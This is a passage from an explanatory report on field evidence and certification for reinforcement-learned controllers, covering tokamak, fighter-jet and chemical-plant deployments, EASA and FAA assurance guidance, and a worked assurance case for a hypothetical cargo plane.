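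Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tried a similar remedy on a machine in China. Their PPO policy controls only the plasma's height. Height control matters because 38% of 251 recent discharges had ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical movement caused 77% of those disruptions.

The researchers built their simulator from measurements of past discharges, but at first it did not match the machine. In one case, the simulated plasma swung widely or escaped control under the usual PID controller, although the real plasma had stayed within bounds. The match improved after they multiplied the simulated position reading by 2.3 and added realistic noise.

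Xing and colleagues trained the policy on one reconstructed discharge and tested it on another, in which the target height rose by 50 millimetres and then returned. The policy's time-weighted error was about twice that of PID when it did not use the accumulated error as an input or correction, and less than half that of PID when it did. Both versions used less coil voltage than PID.

On the real machine, a policy took over in more than ten discharges. In one documented case it had control for 200 milliseconds, and the usual system controlled the rest of the discharge. In seven discharges that Xing and colleagues call representative, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as with PID, and the policy again used less coil effort. These were different discharges from the simulated ones, so comparing the errors does not directly measure the simulator's accuracy.

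Learned plasma control has been slow to enter routine use. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) tested a newer neural-network controller on TCV and still lists routine operation as future work.

### A fighter aircraft with a safety pilot

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight controllers. In 2023, DARPA, the US defence research agency, had AI agents fly it against F-16s flown by human pilots. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the developers, describes agents trained by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents.

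The agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, those simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Engineers added such a rule before the live flights, so the simulated victories came from an easier task. The results of the real dogfights are classified. I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* reports that after the first flights, the programme manager mentioned "some differences" from simulation but no major problems.

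The aircraft has its own protection system, which predates the AI agents. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) states that the pilots never used their own switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the same for the earlier flights. Neither source reports how many times the automatic system intervened.

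Kohler also reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights tested a series of different controllers. A flight without problems on an early version is only indirect evidence about the final version.

Engineers on a later project trained agents to evade missiles, relying on domain randomisation to prepare the agents for the real aircraft. In autumn 2025, crews flew at least five agents against simulated missiles on about six flights, according to Aerospace America. Army Recognition reports more than 100 test points. The crew took over at the end of each run, or earlier if the agent exceeded a safety limit.

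The agents mostly flew as expected, but in one run an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Participants judged the transfer from simulation a success, but neither article gives measurements of how closely the flights matched the simulation.

### Four years in a chemical plant

The longest record comes from a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and make the most of waste heat. FKDPP, an algorithm from the automation company Yokogawa, now does this. It uses kernel functions, which compare the current state with stored examples, instead of a deep network. Its record is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can run a plant, but only indirect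 evidence about neural policies.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, produced with Yokogawa's support, describes how the policy was introduced in stages. Engineers trained it on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and manually entered the ones they accepted. The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems that ENEOS attributed to the model.

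According to Yokogawa (2023), the system handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C during its first year and used 40% less steam than manual control. These conditions are far more varied than those in the other cases. Yokogawa also reports that one control model remained usable after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But its *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that started after the shutdown in early 2022, so the same policy was not used throughout the 35-day test and the years that followed.

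The record of no manual takeovers in the first 35 days also depended on the people in charge. Operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A more cautious team might have stopped it, which would have given the same policy a worse record.

None of these accounts compares the plant's steam use or liquid level with the simulator's predictions. Yokogawa has since installed several cooperating FKDPP agents at a Saudi gas plant. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs unwanted gases. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

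### Finding the cause of a bad flight

When a real test goes badly, the fault may lie outside the policy. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an unusually open account of early problems with an aircraft trained to intercept a target. The policy had trained with 40 to 50 measurements a second, but early flights supplied only 10 to 20. The researchers also could not tell whether the policy or the target-tracking system caused the failed attempts.

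To separate the two, they had the aircraft chase a virtual target. The policy could intercept it, and it flew much as it had in simulation, including a rapid oscillation of the rudder. These results suggested that target tracking was the remaining problem.

The flights also put the policy in a situation that its training had left out, as the earlier experiments on new states had done. Simulated episodes ended when the aircraft reached the target, but the real aircraft kept flying. In three of six runs against a stationary virtual target, the policy then made an aggressive turn to find the target again.

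### Why a clean record can mislead

Even the longest record, four years or about 35,000 hours, is short compared with aviation safety targets. If those hours contained no failures, the failure-free-run formula gives 95% confidence only that failures are rarer than one in about 12,000 hours, assuming that the policy never changed and that all failures were reported. Ten takeovers on EXL-50U, at 200 milliseconds each, would total two seconds.

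Operators also choose when to hand over control. The X-62A's chief test pilot told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. On EXL-50U, the usual PID controller holds some plasmas to within millimetres but lets others oscillate by about 5 centimetres. In the comparison with the learned policy, PID errors were in the millimetre range, which suggests that the policy mostly faced the easier plasmas. Such caution is sensible, but the records therefore contain little evidence about the conditions in which failure is most likely.

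Selective publication can make a poor method look reliable. Suppose ten teams each test a policy on eight manoeuvres, and the policy fails in 20% of manoeuvres. Each team has about a 17% chance of seeing no failures, so the chance that at least one team sees none is about 84%. If only teams with no failures publish, the published results will show a perfect record.

Counting publications can also overstate the evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a survey, notes that two papers on Astrobee describe the same flight. It also covers an earlier project that tested software and wheel commands in orbit on the European satellite OPS-SAT but never achieved closed-loop control by reinforcement learning.

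The benefits of a controller can also be hard to measure. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruise controller trained to smooth stop-and-go traffic, using recorded trips from a Tennessee highway. In simulations of heavy stop-and-go traffic, it saved more than 15% of fuel when 4% of vehicles used it. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a test of learned controllers on 100 vehicles on the same highway in November 2022. A simulator can replay the same traffic with and without a controller, but on a real road nobody can observe how that day's traffic would have flowed without it.

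Finally, a safety filter can hide a policy's failures. The earlier policy follows u = −0.7x but outputs 0 between 0.90 and 0.91. With a working filter, 10,000 runs from random starts would all stay within the safe range, so the record would show no failures. A log of the filter's interventions would show that it replaced an unsafe action in about 50 of those runs, which would have failed without it.

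For this reason, "no takeover" can mean different things. InnoCube's safety software never shut the policy off, but the satellite also capped wheel speeds and torques, which can change an action without triggering a shutdown. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tested a barrier-function filter on the X-62A with a human pilot instead of a learned policy. The pilot deliberately pushed against the limits, and the filter completed all 14 test points. This is evidence about the filter only, because judging a policy that runs behind a filter requires a record of both the actions the policy proposed and the actions the machine carried out.

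## How regulators and assessors combine the evidence

Before a learned controller can fly in a certified aircraft, a regulator has to decide whether its tests, proofs and operating records are together sufficient. Developers often present this evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a main claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. This section uses aviation as its main example because aviation's software rules are strict and its European regulator has published several drafts on machine learning.

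### Why tracing to requirements stops working

Developers of aircraft software usually follow the DO-178 standard. They write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and write code for each one. They must then trace every requirement to code that fulfils it and a test that checks it, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement, so that the program does nothing unplanned. For critical software they also measure how much of the code the tests have run.

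Passing some of these checks does not make a trained network safer. The pendulum policy with two layers of 64 units has 4,481 parameters, but the code that evaluates it is a few lines that multiply, add and apply tanh, so a single test input runs every line. The behaviour comes from the parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement, because each weight affects the action in many states. The code for the earlier policy that outputs 0 between 0.90 and 0.91 could therefore be fully traced and tested.

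*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. Tracing still works for everything around the network. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) scheme, existing standards still apply to the conventional hardware and software, and only the part containing the trained model needs a new method.

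### Learning assurance and the declared domain

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA defines the new method, learning assurance, as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained part must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise and be robust. The developer must justify the training data or scenarios, the training process and the tests of the result.

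Conventional development follows a V shape, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, making the process W-shaped. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, one V covers the data, scenarios and knowledge that shape the model, and the other covers its implementation on the aircraft.

The link between the two is a precise description of the conditions in which the system should work. EASA uses two terms for this. The operational domain describes conditions for the whole system, such as weather, airspeed and type of runway. The operational design domain (ODD) describes them for the trained part, in enough detail to select training data. The car industry uses "operational design domain" for the system-level description, as Werner and colleagues point out, so the term can mean different things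 in different safety documents.

Suppose an aircraft may fly at 18 to 30 metres per second and carry up to 8 kilograms of cargo. In the ODD, these limits would become ranges for the network's inputs and for the quantities that the simulator varies, including sensor error and delay. EASA also expects the domain to record dependencies between quantities. If the aircraft must fly faster than 22 metres per second with a full load, the domain excludes a full load at 18 metres per second, although it allows each value separately.

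Developers then check that the training data cover the ODD, test the model across it, and monitor the aircraft in service to detect when it leaves the ODD. This partly makes up for the missing link between requirement and code. An assessor can't trace an action to a written rule, but can check whether the action occurred under conditions that the developer declared and tested. The essay on the latest draft reports that EASA calls this a "proxy" for traceability.

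The proxy is weaker than the original because a monitor would raise no alarm in the faulty range from 0.90 to 0.91, which lies inside a declared domain of −1 to 1. The ODD shows assessors where evidence is needed, but the evidence still has to come from tests or proofs.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the policy generates its own training data, whereas developers using supervised learning can inspect a fixed set of examples before training. If a developer trains over every allowed airspeed and load but starts each episode in level flight, the policy might never practise recovering from a steep climb. The simulated walker that could not get up after a fall had the same gap in its training. An ODD for such a policy therefore needs to list the starting states as well as the outside conditions, and the developer needs a record of which states training reached.

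Werner and colleagues tested their method for writing an ODD on PyCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large table of advisories. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. They acknowledge that their method meets only some of EASA's objectives, so it cannot provide a complete assurance case. Safety Net, an alternative design in the same field, combines a network with other components so that the compressed data stay correct. It depends on the original table, which a policy trained by reinforcement learning does not have.

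### EASA's documents and their legal force

EASA has developed its approach in stages, and reinforcement learning entered late.

| Document | Date | Reinforcement learning | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Learning assurance does not cover it | Guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects |
| Proposal NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Left for a later extension | Draft specifications, not in force |
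| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Included | Draft guidance |
| Second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Not yet known | None until EASA or the EU adopts rules based on it |

Issue 02 covers supervised learning and, less fully, unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Its opening analysis applies to every kind of learning, so a developer of a reinforcement-learned policy could use it to describe the system's users, tasks and operational domain and to assess its safety. However, Issue 02 has no learning assurance objectives for such a policy.

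Issue 02 also limits how critical a learned component can be. Aviation rules assign each component a level from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA initially accepts supervised learning only at level C or lower, and unsupervised learning only at level D. Conventional rules can allow a lower level for a component when an independent one backs it up, but Issue 02 does not allow this for learned components, so adding a safety filter would not lower the level required of the policy behind it.

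The concept paper is not law, and EASA states that it is not yet definitive guidance. However, EASA may refer to it in the documents that set the terms for certifying a particular aircraft. EASA reported in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers through special conditions, which bind the applicant for the product concerned.

EASA next began making general rules with NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, a binding law. An NPA, or Notice of Proposed Amendment, is draft material on which EASA consults before it issues opinions and decisions, according to EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. Opinions go to the European Commission as the basis for binding law, while decisions adopt EASA's own technical specifications and guidance. The consultation on NPA 2025-07 ran from 10 November 2025 to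 10 March 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. This limit was predictable because EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* based the whole task on Issue 02.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the final concept paper planned under its current roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which EASA calls advanced automation. At Level 1, AI only assists a person, who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person is either remote or not involved.

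A neural flight controller would be at least Level 2, because a pilot can switch it off but cannot review 50 commands a second. For Level 3, the essay on Issue 03 describes two forms of supervision. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring. The X-62A's protection system does something similar, although that aircraft also carries a safety pilot.

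The essay describes two further changes that could affect learned controllers. A system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its assurance level lowered by one, but never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could also gather evidence in "shadow operations", in which a system processes real data. If the system's commands do not reach the aircraft, the trial shows what the policy would have done in states that the existing controller reached. It leaves the closed loop untested because it does not show where the policy's own actions would have taken the aircraft.

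The second NPA is meant to connect the general specifications to the rules for particular fields, such as airworthiness and air traffic management. In EASA's list of consultations from late July 2026, the proposals with 2026 numbers concerned aerodromes and environmental protection. In September, EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation directors about NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 but did not mention a second proposal. The same week, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains. EASA's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) show this phase of work continuing into 2027.

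Systems with real authority may take much longer to approve. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems with human safeguards, before 2035. He gave 2050 as the date for approval of fully unsupervised systems.

### Other standards, and policies that keep learning

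Issue 02 covers only models that are frozen when EASA approves them. In comments to Halldale on NPA 2025-07, EASA said it does not permit continuous or online learning during operation in certified environments. Developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process, and operators must monitor the model in service.

Such a process cannot handle online learning. At 50 steps a second, the earlier rule that adjusts the gain K after every step produces 180,000 versions of the controller in an hour, and nobody can review each one before it acts. A developer would instead have to prove a property that holds for every gain the rule could produce. No such general proof exists for deep networks.

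The rule would exclude the simulated Cessna controller whose extra layers learn in flight. It does not obviously exclude a policy with memory, such as the RAPTOR quadrotor controller, because its weights stay fixed. An assessor would still need evidence about the histories the memory could hold, because two copies with identical weights can act differently in the same state if their memories differ.

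The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) starts from a similar distinction. It treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing, as different assurance problems. The roadmap is a plan and contains no certification requirements. The agency favours introducing AI gradually, beginning with lower-risk uses.

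The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard for AI in safety-related aviation products, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In late 2025, Werner and colleagues expected it to be first published in 2026. Work on the first version has focused on models trained offline, so it does not cover policies that learn in flight. Such a standard gains legal weight when a regulator accepts it as a way to comply with a rule. EASA plans to use the working group's progress in developing its own guidance.

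Outside aviation, IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It requires engineers to analyse the impact of any modification and return to the affected stage of development. This process works for periodic retraining but not for a controller that changes at every step. A related report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts AI technologies by whether existing functional-safety standards can cover them fully, partly with additional methods, or not at all. The report sets no requirements, so a developer cannot claim to comply with it in the usual sense.

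AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build an assurance argument for a machine-learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. Developers can return to an earlier stage if they find a problem late. This suits reinforcement learning, because designers often have to change the reward or the simulator after seeing how a policy behaves. Retraining between versions also fits the process, but continuous learning would change the policy before developers had finished the argument for the previous version. AMLAS-RL organises evidence, and following it does not give a developer legal approval.

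### A simulated qualification for air traffic control

In the UK, researchers have tried to assess AI agents with a process designed for people. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs the country's en route air traffic control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of one of the project's agents, describes a PPO policy with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and about 8,320 parameters.

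The policy's inputs are the bearings, distances and vertical separations between aircraft, each aircraft's distance from its planned route, and the time since the last action. It recommends turns, climbs and descents. Its reward encourages keeping aircraft apart and near their routes, and avoiding excessive or oscillating instructions. It was trained in a simulation of London's airspace that draws on data from more than 20 million flights.

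The qualification process, Machine Basic Training, adapts a curriculum that NATS uses for trainee controllers. Certified assessors watch agents handle simulated traffic and grade their safety, controlling, planning and coordination against the standards for human trainees. The case study reports that the reinforcement-learned agent has completed this process. However, it later says the process assessed rules-based and optimisation-based agents, and raises the question of whether the reinforcement-learned agent should take the same assessment. These statements are inconsistent, so the case study does not establish that the reinforcement-learned agent has completed the process.

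The live trial in the case study is a plausible future scenario in which a frozen policy advises a human controller, who can accept, change or reject each recommendation. The agent is still being researched and evaluated in simulation, and the UK has no established route for approving reinforcement learning in live air traffic control. The Civil Aviation Authority's current guidance on AI is relevant but incomplete.

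Even a clear pass in a qualification would show less about a network than about a person. When a trainee answers well, assessors can infer that the trainee understands the principles and will apply them to unfamiliar traffic. A network can do well in every exercise and then fail after a change that no person would find important. Witty and colleagues found this kind of failure in a game-playing network. A qualification for networks would therefore need many more variations of each exercise than one for people.

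The case study also suggests showing the human controller the critic's value estimate as a sign of confidence, but warns that the estimate's relation to real safety margins needs testing. If the critic overestimates reward in unfamiliar states, as that game-playing network did, the display could show high confidence when the controller most needs a warning.

### An assurance case for a neural flight-control loop

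A hypothetical small uncrewed cargo plane illustrates how the kinds of evidence can be combined. The plane uses a frozen policy to set its elevator 50 times a second and hold its pitch. A safety filter checks each command and can hand over to a conventional controller. The top-level claim is that the plane has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the safe pitch limit during a one-hour flight within the declared domain.

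| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared domain matches real use | Weather records, cargo plans and routes | Future flights resemble past ones | Flight logs show stronger gusts than declared |
| The policy works across the domain | Tests of new combinations of load, speed and gust | No failures lie between the tested points | A stress test finds a failure inside the domain |
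| Pitch stays within limits for ten seconds from any allowed start | Reachability proof | The model's error bound holds, and the tool is sound | A simulated run leaves the proved set |
| The model is accurate enough | 300 flights that stay within the error bound | These flights represent normal use | A measured error exceeds the bound |
| Failures are rare over a whole flight | 30,000 clean simulated flights without the filter | The simulated conditions have realistic frequencies | Failures in new random runs raise the estimate above the target |
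| The filter stops unsafe commands | Proof for the filter, and 300 tests with deliberately bad commands | The filter's sensors and model are correct | The aircraft exceeds the limit with the filter active |
| The installed policy is the tested one | Comparison of weights, outputs and timing on the flight computer | The comparison covers the arithmetic used in flight | The same input gives a different command |
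| The system detects when it leaves the domain | Tests of alarms and handover | The alarm leaves time to act | The aircraft leaves the domain without an alarm |

The claims only partly support each other. The proof covers every starting state in its set but holds for only ten seconds, while the simulated flights last an hour but cover only a sample of conditions. The proof and the simulations both depend on the model, so the 300 real flights limit how much the case can show.

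After 30,000 simulated flights without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the simulated failure rate is below 0.01%. This meets the target, provided that the pitch limit in those runs was tightened to allow for the model's error. After 300 real flights that all stay within the model's error bound, the developer can be 95% confident only that the aircraft exceeds that bound on fewer than about 1% of flights. Adding the two limits gives a possible failure rate of 1.01%, about 100 times the target. A million more simulated flights could lower this total by at most 0.01 percentage points.

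The filter could close the gap. If it catches every bad command in 300 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of bad commands. If its failures are independent of the policy's, the combined failure rate is at most 1% of 1.01%, or about 1 in 10,000. All three bounds hold together with at least 85% confidence.

The weak point is the assumption that the policy and the filter fail independently. If both read the same pitch sensor, and that sensor fails on one flight in 1,000 and misleads both, the failure rate would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the target, however well each part did in its own tests. An error in the model could have the same effect if the filter uses that model to predict the next state. The developer would need to give the filter a separate sensor and run the 300 filter tests in conditions where the model is least accurate.

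Using a proof as evidence also requires evidence that the proof tool is reliable. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its outputs, but that a tool whose unchecked output supports safety work should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning applies to a program that verifies networks, since rounding errors can make a proof unsound. The developer could check the proof with a second tool, or simulate runs from the edges of the proved set to look for behaviour that contradicts it.

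This case would not be enough to certify the controller of a passenger aircraft, where loss of pitch control could be catastrophic. The target rate for such failures is about one per billion flight hours. Issue 02 would also exclude the policy because of its training method and the criticality of its task.

### Gaps that a well-organised case can hide

Critics object that people write assurance cases to win approval and therefore look for evidence that supports the claims. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

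A table with every cell filled can also make weak evidence look complete. If each of the eight assumptions above independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 66%. This calculation leaves out assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, the case contains nothing about ice on the wings, which could change the aircraft's response without changing any quantity that the alarm monitors.

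The Bluebird case study describes several gaps of this kind. The agent trained on complete data, but live radar data may arrive late or incomplete, and both the agent and the controller might fail to notice. The reward may also give too little weight to a rare but dangerous situation. The policy would then consistently make the wrong decision in that situation, and explanations of its decisions might not reveal the mistake, because the policy would be doing what training rewarded.

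The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems, whose decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Explanations of a system's decisions would help investigators after an accident and could help developers find an unstated assumption. They are less useful to a pilot during a flight, because nobody can read reasons for 50 commands a second. An explanation can also be convincing but wrong, so it cannot replace a test or a proof that the aircraft stays within its limits.

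Defenders of assurance cases reply that the gaps exist whether or not anyone writes a case, and that a written assumption is easier to challenge. In the last column of the table, the developer commits in advance to observations that would count against the claims, which makes those observations harder to explain away later. An assessor who sees that the filter and the policy share a sensor can reject the calculation without finding a fault in the network.

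The reply is convincing only if someone other than the developer looks for those observations and has the power to act on them. EASA suggests that authorities ask what test evidence and access they need, and which parts require independent assessment. For the cargo plane, an independent team should be able to run its own stress tests on the frozen policy. The operator should also have to report every action the filter replaces and every measured error outside the model's bound. If either shows that a claim in the case is false, the operator should have to stop using the policy.
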